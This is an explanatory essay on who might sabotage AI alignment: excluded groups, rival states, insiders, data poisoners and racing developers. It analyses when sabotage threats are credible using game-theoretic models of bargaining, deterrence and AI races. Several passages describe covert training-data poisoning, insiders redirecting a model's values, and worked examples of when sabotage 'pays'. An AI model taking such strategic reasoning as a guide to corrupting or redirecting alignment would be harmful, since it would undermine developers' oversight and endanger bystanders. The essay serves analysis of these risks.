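# Who could sabotage AI alignment, and whether their threats are believable

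## Why the choice of an AI's values could give people a reason to sabotage it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits that its makers intend. Many writers use the word more loosely. *Justice After Identity* (2026), an essay on language models and justice, defines it at its broadest as a system behaving consistently with human intentions, preferences or values. A misaligned AI, in the sense that matters for sabotage, is a capable system whose goals match no human group's values. The usual examples are deliberately silly. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes an imaginary AI that learned from the problem of making humans smile and went on to cover the solar system in tiny smiley faces, which nobody wants, whatever their religion or politics.

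Researchers usually split alignment into a technical problem (how to get values into a machine) and a normative one. The literature review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes the normative problem as which values to build in and who gets to decide. Solving the technical problem makes the normative one more pressing, since the machine will then act on the values somebody chose. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that the split assumes a "correct" set of values exists to be found. It argues that the main task is to identify which humans count, which of their values count, and how people continue to negotiate them.

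Any choice of values for an AI leaves somebody out. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives an everyday example: a user asks an AI to "gender" an email draft, the AI refuses because its makers forbade it, and the user has to live by other people's norms. According to the paper, if this is coercion, the coercer is the person or organisation that set the rule, but whether it is coercion depends on background conditions. Presumably one such condition is whether the user can take the request elsewhere, which nobody could do if a single AI were dominant. Even a high-minded standard excludes some people. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow human aspirations and not human flaws, proposes a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allows values to differ only above that minimum. People whose values violate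 the minimum are then an excluded group, meaning people whose values the choosers leave out, or who believe they have been left out.

Being left out does not by itself give people a reason to fight. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out that people with different preferences live side by side all the time, and that trouble starts when they want something scarce, such as a single apple. An AI that made everyone rich might prevent conflicts over scarce goods, but many people care about how the world goes as well as about their own lives. For example, someone who thinks that nobody anywhere should own an artificial mind as a slave will not accept such ownership in exchange for personal wealth.

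### A proposal meant to remove the motive

Yudkowsky worked on this worry early, at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Under CEV, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would model each living person well enough to work out their volition on much harder questions. It would estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

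Agreement here depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a faint preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a firm one of 10%. Forbidding something also takes less agreement than bringing about something specific. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki page on which Yudkowsky later restated the idea, gives two extreme cases. Nearly everyone would want not to become raw material for paperclips, so the AI prevents that. People would go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so the AI leaves pizza alone. The rule for combining wishes matters a great deal to minorities. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers AIs that borrow the Condorcet criterion from voting theory, under which an option that beats every other option one-on-one must win. This criterion ignores how strongly people feel,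 so a bare majority united behind one outcome gets it even if everyone else dreads it.

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) includes among its design goals to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", meaning the procedure the programmers start the AI with. It supports this goal with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers are about to build a superintelligence and honestly fear getting it wrong. An outsider cannot persuade them to build in his values. He might persuade them to distrust their present selves and have the AI extrapolate what everybody would want, because they would want him to do the same if he were building it. They can't get him to include only Islam, since he would never listen. Each side can hope that the extrapolation will favor its values, and neither has to concede defeat beforehand.

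Arbital gives the same argument without the terrorists. Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated wishes to differ. Alice would like the AI to follow hers, but she has no argument that would persuade Carol, Dennis or Evelyn, who have their own wishes. Including everyone's wishes is the option they can all settle on without further bargaining (a Schelling point), and it is easier to accept while nobody knows what the procedure will output.

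This may remove only part of the motive for sabotage. Yudkowsky sets aside anyone who simply wants to own the world, and any project without the moral caution to suspect itself of error. He says he doesn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. His argument therefore applies only to people who already accept that they may be wrong. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that the fundamentalists and the atheist would turn out to share one extrapolated volition. It argues that people hold the thick, particular morality of their own culture, and that a morality that pleased everyone would have to be thin, if it exists at all. A believer who treats scripture as the final authority has little reason to welcome a procedure that might lead him to give up that belief.

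CEV could also produce excluded groups of its own. Yudkowsky concedes that if humanity's wishes fell into two blocs, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the 20%, and he declines to rule this out in advance, because writing in protections would amount to the programmers taking over the world. Arbital later sketches a safeguard:

- The AI extrapolates everyone, then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, who may only accept or reject the general result.
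- If they reject it, the AI repeats the general extrapolation without those parts of people that would, given unchecked power, act with no concern for others.
- The contributors vote again, and a second rejection shuts the AI down safely.

That would spare the contributors a future they found monstrous, but it would also give a veto to the people everyone else has most reason to watch.

A commenter on the Arbital page raises what is probably the most awkward difficulty. If the purpose is to prevent conflict, the natural method is to give each person enough influence that they gain nothing by defecting. Equal weights instead cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. Equal inclusion thus removes a motive for sabotage from people who would otherwise have got less than an equal share, but gives one to people who would have got more, and who are much better placed to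 act on it.

The same dispute arose in the comments under *Moral Alignment*, a forum post in favour of AI that serves all sentient beings. One commenter held that humans belong in the extrapolation because they are the coalition that controls future AI, and that animals stay out because nobody needs to coordinate with them. Another replied that a real bargain on those terms would heavily favour company staff and heads of state, and that equal weight for all was too implausible to be worth discussing as a practical outcome. The first answered that a lopsided deal would set people racing for control until they lost everything in the collateral damage. Both relied mostly on intuition. But this argument for including people works only if they could do damage when left out. Arbital includes small children and uncontacted tribes for other reasons, partly out of decency and partly to keep the boundary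 simple. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects that CEV leaves out sentient non-humans. If he is right, they are an excluded class with a grievance that they can press only through human advocates.

Arbital calls CEV far too hard for a first attempt at powerful AI and suggests starting with a system that carries out limited tasks. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, another forum post, predicts that an AI that follows instructions will be easier to build than one that holds humanity's values. It also predicts that the people in charge, who prefer their own values to the average of everyone's, will use the difficulty as an excuse not to build the second kind. If so, the early systems will exclude far more people than CEV would, and those people will still have the motive to fight that Yudkowsky hoped to design away.

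### Misaligning, stopping and redirecting

Sabotage is a deliberate act that makes an alignment effort fail, stop or serve other ends. The people it would hurt vary greatly with the saboteur's aim.

A saboteur who made the AI misaligned would bring about the smiley faces or something like them, and would die with everyone else or at least lose whatever they were fighting for. It is hard to say who would want this, apart from the few agents Yudkowsky calls spoilants, who truly prefer outcomes that others find terrible.

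Stopping or delaying the AI leaves people roughly in the world they already have, without whatever good the AI would have done. Many people favour stopping or delaying it because they fear misaligned AI. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *we're all in this together* argues that everyone, including China, could cooperate on a ban because almost nobody gains from human extinction, but does not believe that people could cooperate on building an AI to bring about a utopia.

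Some saboteurs may want to redirect an AI, which means getting it to serve their own values in place of someone else's. This aim has the most obvious appeal because it benefits whoever succeeds, though it harms those who lose out. A commenter under *Moral Alignment* sees a massive incentive for minority groups to seize control of the target, meaning the values the AI is aligned to, because every possible target is probably a moral catastrophe by somebody's standards. Redirecting can be done openly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that when developers collect people's values as free text, slogans such as "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values" crowd out what people personally care about, and the target becomes open to lobbying and wedge politics. The AI then drifts towards the values of whoever has cultural or political power.

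But a clumsy attempt to redirect an AI's values can produce a misaligned AI that nobody intended. When people asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda built an AI, his first answer was that it would tile the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He meant that zealots who tried to install their values without solving the technical problem would fail just as a well-meaning university lab would, and that the lab was more likely to build an AI first.

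### When a threat should move anyone

Suppose an excluded group threatens sabotage unless a developer takes the group's values into account. The risk of refusing depends on the group's capacity and the threat's credibility. Capacity is how likely the group's attempt is to have the intended effect. The threat is credible if the group would be better off carrying it out than backing down. If either capacity or credibility is close to zero, the developer can refuse at little risk. For example, a hypothetical group with a 50% chance of succeeding but only a 1% chance of following through adds half a percentage point of risk. A group that is certain to try but has a 0.5% chance of succeeding adds the same amount.

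Intent is what the group wants to bring about. It is easier to find evidence for than capacity or credibility, because people announce it. Manifestos and angry posts provide little evidence of capacity, and they are weaker evidence of credibility than they seem, because a group that was bluffing would write the same things.

A threat must be credible to win a concession. Someone who secretly plants corrupting text in a training set demands nothing, so they don't need anyone to believe them. The objection that a misaligned AI would kill the saboteur too is therefore a good reason to doubt a blackmailer's threat, but it is a reason to doubt that someone would attack secretly only to the extent that they see the danger and care about it.

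| Actor | Likely aim | Access | Would the act harm the actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states | Stop or delay a competitor's AI; redirect it by theft | Spies, cyberattacks, armed force | Delay itself does little harm; retaliation might do a lot |
| Rival developers | Get their own AI, with their own values, in place first | Their own staff, chips and models | Yes, if haste leaves their system misaligned |
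| Insiders at a developer | Redirect the model | Training data, code, the model itself | Little if the change works as planned; severely if it misaligns a powerful system |
| Outsiders who poison training data | Redirect or corrupt the model | Public text that developers collect | Usually not, unless the damage spreads to a powerful system's goals |
| Political opponents (lawful opposition) | Stop, delay or redirect | Votes, courts, lobbying, protest | They give up some benefits of AI |
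| Violent movements | Stop or delay | Physical access to people and buildings | Prison and public revulsion, more than anything an AI does |

Hardly anyone in the table tries to produce a misaligned AI. Where one results, it is mostly an accidental effect of pursuing another goal.

### The trouble with calling people saboteurs

One objection to listing political opponents in the same table as spies and arsonists is that it gives AI companies an excuse to ignore their critics. If human survival depends on alignment, then anyone who sues an AI company or votes against its data centre seems to be endangering humanity, and the company need not answer them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats a similar charge by Gebru and Torres, that treating misaligned AI as a danger to human survival helps those who build and deploy AI to evade accountability. The charge is more about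 portraying AI as dangerous in general than about sabotage, but calling opponents saboteurs would make accountability easier to evade.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) gives a reason to treat opponents as more than a security threat. It defines legitimacy as the widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that those who wield it do so rightfully. A system can do exactly what its makers intend and still lack legitimacy, and the essay cites social media as evidence that this leads to political and social backlash. On this view, a hostile public may be objecting that nobody gave developers the authority they are using, and better security would not address that objection.

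Dissenters and saboteurs differ in the means they use. Lawsuits, strikes, votes, protest and open lobbying are lawful opposition, while sabotage is covert or violent. Their effects can be the same, since a court order can halt a project as surely as a cyberattack. Calling an act sabotage doesn't imply that it was wrong. Alignment means that an AI does what its makers intend, and makers can intend terrible things. Someone who secretly wrecked the al-Qaeda project in Yudkowsky's example, just before it succeeded, would also be a saboteur.

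## When a threat to sabotage alignment is believable

Whether a group would gain by carrying out a threat depends on how much it values each possible outcome. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assigns numbers to these values in a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is an AI disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds first, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper uses this scale to work out how much competing teams will cut corners on safety, but it works just as well for saboteurs.

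With an enmity of 0.7, a group values its rival's aligned AI at 0.3, which means it would be indifferent between getting that AI for certain and taking a lottery with a 30% chance of its own AI and a 70% chance of disaster. This is already an intense dislike, and presumably most people who complain about a chatbot's politics feel much less.

Suppose the only thing a group can do is turn its rival's aligned AI into a misaligned one. If it succeeds, it gets 0 instead of 1 − e, so it gains only if its enmity, e, is greater than 1. Even a group with an enmity of 0.95 should leave the AI alone, whatever its capacity. If its attempts work only one time in ten, its expected loss is a tenth as large, but it is still a loss. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1 but leave it out of their model, and very few groups seem likely to have it. If any other group threatens to wreck an AI's alignment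 and would gain nothing else by it, the threat isn't believable.

I find no fault in the arithmetic, but it assumes that sabotage can only destroy.

The scale also omits the outcome where nobody builds the AI. A group that values the present world at 0.5 and its rival's AI at 0.3 would gain from delaying that AI without causing ruin, even if it ranked ruin last.

### Sabotage as a gamble on a better deal

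Sabotage can also be worthwhile when it might force a rival to negotiate again. For example, if a group with an enmity of 0.7 backs down, its rival might have a 90% chance of building an aligned AI and a 10% chance of failing and causing a disaster. If the group sabotages the project instead, the damage may force the rival to accept a new deal, under which the AI partly follows the group's values and is worth 0.6 to the group. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

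| Outcome | Value to the group | Chance if it backs down | Chance if it sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New deal | 0.6 | 0% | 40% |
| Rival's aligned AI | 0.3 | 90% | 40% |
| Disaster | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| **Expected value** | | **0.27** | **0.36** |

The group does better by sabotaging the project, even though sabotage doubles the risk of the outcome it likes least. Its threat is credible at an enmity well below 1.

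In general, write r for the chance of a new deal, v for the deal's value to the group, and Δ for the disaster risk that sabotage adds. Sabotage pays when

r × (v − (1 − e)) > Δ × (1 − e).

The left side is the chance of a deal times the improvement it brings. The right side is the added risk of disaster times what the group would lose in a disaster. In the example, the improvement and the loss are both 0.3, so the chance of a deal only has to exceed the added risk. If the risk of disaster rises by 10 percentage points to 20%, a 10% chance of a deal is enough to break even. If the chance of a deal stays at 40%, the group could accept a disaster risk of up to 50%.

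Milder opponents have much less reason to risk sabotage. A group with an enmity of 0.2 values the rival's AI at 0.8, and a new deal might raise that to 0.9. To offset each percentage point of added disaster risk, sabotage must raise the chance of a new deal by eight percentage points. If sabotage raises the risk of disaster from 10% to 20%, the group breaks even only if every attempt that avoids disaster leads to a deal.

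The example also leaves out punishment. Sabotage gains the group 0.09, so an expected loss of 0.1 from prison or retaliation would deter it. A 40% chance of forcing a powerful developer to renegotiate is also very generous. A group that could only annoy the developer would have a chance close to zero, and its threat would again not be believable.

### When the saboteur misjudges the danger

A group acts on its own estimates, which may be badly wrong. Suppose sabotage would actually lead to disaster 60% of the time, to a new deal 10% of the time and to the rival's AI the other 30%. Sabotage would then be worth 0.15 to the group, much less than the 0.27 from backing down. But if the group thinks AI disasters are mostly science fiction, it may believe that sabotage leaves the risk of disaster at 10%. Sabotage then seems to be worth 0.30, so the group goes ahead. A developer who reasoned from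 the true risk would have mistaken the threat for a bluff.

Thomas Schelling (1956) makes the same point about deterrence in *An Essay on Bargaining*, that the prospect of mutual destruction can't deter an adversary who doesn't understand it. People can also overestimate the danger. A group that thinks the rival's AI has an 80% chance of causing disaster even without sabotage values backing down at only 0.06, so it has little to lose by refusing.

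In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to doubt that the developer could just explain the danger. He imagines two sides dividing $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each side on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each side between $31 and $69. But if each side feels certain it would win, it values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy both.

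Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so rational disagreement must come from private information. The sides could in principle share that information, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. A developer similarly has a reason to tell would-be saboteurs that sabotage will kill everyone, whether or not it is true, so the saboteurs have a reason to discount the warning. The saboteurs also struggle to prove their capacity. Fearon notes that states that reveal how they plan to win may lose their advantage. Similarly, if a group showed a developer how it could get into the training system, the developer would soon block that route.

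### Making a threat that would hurt the threatener

Some threats would leave the group worse off if it carried them out, even by its own estimates. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, treats this as normal for threats. In his game, the victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts that choice or punishes it. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the threatener has to make it plausible enough that the victim complies. Announcing the punishment isn't enough, since, as Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment*, nations have bluffed, and have also made sincere threats and then changed their minds.

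Schelling's main answer is that a bargainer can gain by giving up some freedom of choice. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Threats can work the same way. Someone who visibly carries explosives that will go off if anyone attacks him deters attackers better than someone who would have to decide whether to set them off.

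Such a commitment must be difficult to undo, and the other side must know about it. In the house example, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. A group planning sabotage has a worse problem, because showing the developer a device that automatically corrupts its model would help the developer remove the device, while keeping the device secret makes the commitment hard to prove. States are better placed, since they can display some weapons without making them useless. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions another option, carrying out part of the threat as a demonstration. That might convince a developer of the group's capacity, but carrying out a small part is poor evidence that the group would go through with something suicidal.

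A group may only need to threaten a risk of ruin, rather than certain ruin. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) devotes a chapter to "the threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his illustration from another book, in which two climbers argue while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither could believably threaten to jump, but one could move about near the edge, where a slip would kill them both, until the other gave in. This threat is far easier to believe because he has to accept only a small risk of death.

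On the enmity scale, this kind of contest favours the side that hates the other's success more. When one percentage point of probability shifts from the developer's success to disaster, the developer loses 0.01 in expected value, while a group with an enmity of 0.7 loses only 0.003. The group can therefore tolerate more than three times as much added risk for the same loss. The contest is still dangerous for the group, which may lose control of the risk before anyone concedes.

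### Reputation and its limits

A threatener might accept a loss now to make its later threats believable. The economist Reinhard Selten showed why this is harder to justify than it seems. In his example, a chain has shops in twenty towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to open. A price war would cost the chain more than sharing that town's market, but fighting the first competitor might scare off the rest.

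The reasoning starts from the last town, where the chain has no later competitors to scare and so shares the market. The competitor in the nineteenth town can work this out, and knows that a fight there would not affect the twentieth. The same reasoning runs back to the first town, so the chain never fights and every competitor opens. This argument uses what Selten called subgame perfection, which he introduced in 1965 to discard unreasonable equilibria of a game, according to Econlib. It requires each player's plan to be the best choice at every point the game could reach, which rules out empty threats.

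In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) found it disturbing that this logic disagrees with plausible behaviour, and thought that explaining the disagreement needed a theory of limited rationality. Trockel (1986) also treats the credibility of threats as central to the debate, and notes that the formal analysis does not confirm the deterrence Selten found plausible.

The result changes if there is a small chance that the threatener is stubborn by nature, because a calculating threatener can then gain by imitating a stubborn one. Competitors can no longer be sure that the chain store will give way. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) traces this idea to several papers from 1982. Fearon gives Finland and the Chechens as real examples of a small state or group that may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subjugate.

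But a reputation is useful only if somebody is left to impress. A group that survives a limited act of sabotage can use it to make its next threat more believable, which it couldn't do after causing an AI disaster. Reputation can therefore explain why a group would carry out an attack that harms itself but is survivable, but it gives the group almost no reason to carry out one that would ruin everyone.

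### Why a promise to share may not prevent an attack

If both sides would lose from sabotage, the developer could offer to share control or benefits once its AI is running. Fearon's analysis of rising powers suggests why a group might refuse the offer. He considers two states that divide something valuable every year while one grows stronger. As that state gains power, it can demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to an earlier promise.

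Suppose, for example, that the whole prize is worth 1 a year, and both states value each year at 90% of the year before, so that owning it for ever is worth 10. The weaker state has a 50% chance of winning a war today and would lose 0.5 by fighting, so war is worth 4.5 to it. An even split for ever would be worth 5, and both sides would prefer that to war. But next year the stronger state's chance of victory will rise to 90%, and it can then leave the weaker state only 0.05 a year, just enough to deter it from fighting. Even if the stronger state hands over the entire prize this year, the weaker state can expect only 1.45 in total, less than the 4.5 it expects from war today, so it fights now.

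Neither side has misunderstood anything here, and the stronger state need not be especially greedy. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear a future attack. A group facing a developer on the verge of building a dominant AI could be in the same position, and its bargaining power might also disappear altogether. It would then have a reason to act early, while it could still do some damage.

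The same problem also makes sabotage less attractive. In the worked example, the new deal was worth 0.6 because the developer kept to it. If the group expects the developer to break the deal as soon as the AI works, the deal is worth about the same as the rival's AI, 0.3, and the group gains nothing from sabotage. A rational group would therefore demand something the developer can't easily take back, such as a share of actual control over the system. Fearon describes a similar remedy for states, in which the rising power gives up some sources of its new strength to avoid an attack.

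Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible, because the sides can compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. He cites Mafia bosses who used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that apparent indivisibility is really another commitment problem. Two sides that want an AI to have different values could draw lots, even if it can have only one set. Both might prefer a lottery to a fight beforehand, but it would work only if the loser accepted the result and the winner could not rig it.

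### What a believed threat can buy

The mathematician John Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, developed a theory of bargaining in which threats affect the final split even if nobody carries them out. Abreu and Pearce summarise it as a game in two stages. Each side chooses a threat, and the two threats together determine the fallback, meaning what each side gets if bargaining fails. The sides then choose the split that maximises

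(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the shares they receive and d₁ and d₂ are their fallbacks. When they are dividing a fixed amount that both value equally, each gets its fallback plus half of whatever remains.

Suppose a developer and an excluded group are dividing 1 unit of influence over an AI. Without a deal, the developer can expect 0.7 and the group nothing. They split the remaining 0.3 equally, giving the developer 0.85 and the group 0.15. If the group can threaten to cut the developer's fallback to 0.3, the remainder grows to 0.7 and the split becomes 0.65 to 0.35. The group gains 0.2, half the damage it threatened, without carrying out the threat.

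A threat can benefit the group even if carrying it out would hurt the group, provided it would hurt the developer more. If carrying it out also left the group 0.2 worse off, the developer would get 0.75 and the group 0.25. The group would gain even more from a believed threat to reduce the developer's fallback to zero, since the two sides would then split the unit equally. The group could therefore gain a lot by threatening something it might not intend to do.

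Nash assumes that threats are binding, so if the two sides fail to agree, they have to do what they threatened. He also writes in his introduction that the agreement "should be assumed to be enforceable". In a dispute over sabotage, though, the developer doubts whether the group would carry out its threat. Nash's numbers show what a credible threat would be worth, but they can't show that a particular threat is credible.

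Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the sides interact repeatedly. In their earlier paper, a player can secure nearly the share Nash predicts by demanding it every period and carrying out the threat until the other side gives in. This fits a strike or repeated interference with a project better than a single act that destroys everything. The result also requires contracts that both sides can enforce. Without them, a great many outcomes are possible, and the theory does not single out one. This makes the result hard to apply to AI, where Fearon's problem is that nobody may be able to enforce a promise to share.

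### Whether to reward threats

If a developer pays one group to leave its AI alone, other groups learn that the capacity to do damage is worth having. Refusing to pay can remove the motive for sabotage. In the worked example, sabotage was better for the group than backing down only because it might lead to a new deal. If the developer will never renegotiate, and the 40% chance of a new deal goes to its AI instead, sabotage is worth 0.24 to the group. Backing down is worth 0.27, so a rational group backs down.

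Schelling says that protection against extortion depends on refusing to negotiate, or on being unable or unavailable to do so. He half-seriously suggests a law confining a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, so that kidnappers could find nobody to pay the ransom. A developer could try something similar by publishing a rule against concessions to anyone who threatens sabotage, and giving its managers no power to change it.

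But refusal is a commitment too, and can fail in the same ways. The group must learn of it before making its own commitment. If the two sides commit at the same time, or the group doesn't believe the developer will refuse, both lose. The developer may also want to give in once an attack has damaged its project. And refusal has little effect on someone who attacks secretly and asks for nothing, or who wants only delay.

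A developer that refuses to compromise can also endanger people outside the dispute. Suppose the group has already committed itself, and the developer can either refuse and face a 20% risk of disaster or offer a compromise that keeps the risk at 10%. The developer values its own AI at 1 and the compromise at 0.8. It refuses, because refusing is worth 0.8 to it (80% of 1) and compromising is worth 0.72 (90% of 0.8). Bystanders who care mainly about avoiding disaster would much prefer the compromise. The developer can reasonably answer that giving in would invite more threats, but by refusing it risks other people's lives as well as its own.

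A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by making the AI less objectionable before anyone threatens it. If the other numbers in the worked example stay the same, sabotage no longer beats backing down once the group values the developer's AI at 0.48 or more. The developer doesn't have to match the new deal the group might win by force, which would still be worth 0.6.

Whether a concession rewards extortion depends on who gets it. Giving more to groups that can do more damage encourages people to acquire that capacity. The developer can avoid this by including people's values whether or not they could hurt the project. But the most powerful groups might still expect to get more by making threats, as the commenter on Arbital argued about equal weights.

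## Rivals who race ahead with less safe systems

A rival developer can defeat an alignment effort without threatening anyone, by being the first to finish a powerful system and checking it less carefully. If that system turns out to be misaligned, the more careful developer's work comes too late to help. A rival that doesn't finish first can still do damage, because a careful developer with a competitor close behind has a reason to hurry. Racing is not sabotage, since nobody intends alignment to fail, and it is usually lawful.

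Armstrong and colleagues designed the model behind the enmity scale to work out how much safety teams give up under this kind of pressure.

### Why careful teams cut corners

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

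The size of µ determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution helps a team no more than a modest improvement in skill. If µ is 0.1, a reckless novice easily beats a careful expert.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and nobody causes a disaster, so the race is worth 0.5 to each. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and a win still avoids disaster nine times out of ten, so the race is now worth about 0.54 to it. The other team has the same reason to cut, and then the first can gain by cutting again. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where each team again wins half the time, but half of those wins are disasters, so the race is worth only 0.25 to each.

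The general result comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by cutting safety slightly further. Suppose every team has safety s and one team lowers its own by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because a success of its own is worth e more than a rival's, and either succeeds with probability s. The gain is therefore ε × s × e/µ.
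- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins now end in disaster slightly more often. This costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ / (e × n),

or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives a safety level of exactly 1, so neither team cuts safety. With five such teams it gives 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises to 60%. A team with four competitors is unlikely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

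If we extend the formula to an enmity of 1.5, which Armstrong and colleagues do not do, the risk of disaster with two teams is 67%. The derivation above does not require e to be below 1.

### Why knowing more can make the race worse

The teams behave differently if each knows its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. A weak team then knows that it can win only by taking risks, while a strong one can afford to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues find that each team chooses

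s = x / (e × n − e + 1),

again capped at 1. The most capable team still wins. With two teams and µ = 1, its capability is 2/3 on average, so at an enmity of 1 its average safety is only 1/3.

If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between them. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or total safety if Δ/e is above 1. On these assumptions, a narrow lead is very dangerous. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead, with an enmity of 1, accepts a 90% risk of disaster to stay in front.

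The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams with µ = 1. The middle row uses the same formulas with the enmity of 0.7 from earlier examples.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 61% | 54% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. At an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because a leader who can see that it is far ahead has less need to cut corners on safety. More competitors usually increase the risk, but under private knowledge they can reduce it when skill matters a lot. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because all five are unlikely to be weak.

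AI developers advertise their test scores, so the case where every team's capability is public is probably the closest to the real race. In that case the most capable team always wins, and any disaster comes from its own AI, though a rival contributes to the danger by being close in capability.

### How well the model fits

The model has a single winner, which makes sense if the first powerful AI determines the outcome for everyone. If several developers reach a similar level within months of one another, second place is worth more and developers have less reason to cut corners. But the danger would then remain even if the winner were careful, because the other developers' systems could still cause a disaster. If five developers each released a system with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%.

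The assumption that each increase in safety slows development by the same amount is more doubtful. Some safety work makes a product better, because customers don't want an agent that attacks strangers' computers. Carelessness can also damage a developer's reputation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on this in his argument for a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He claims those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

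Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if, as he thinks, even the best practices are inadequate. In addition, a failure damages a company's reputation only if people notice it and survive it.

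A newer model drops the assumption that both sides must race. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes the model, which comes from a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two players can each race or pause, and the result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear being the only one to do so. In a fourth outcome, called Subversion in the preprint, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

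Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but cutting off its chip supply does not have the same effect, according to the column. If so, a leader cannot make a pause safe simply by holding its rivals back.

### Who is close enough to race

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The newsletter writer Alberto argues instead, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for* that the United States is ahead but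 that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief may matter more than the exact gap, because a developer that has given up hope of winning has no reason to cut corners on safety. A government that has given up hope might instead attack the leader's project, which is the danger behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

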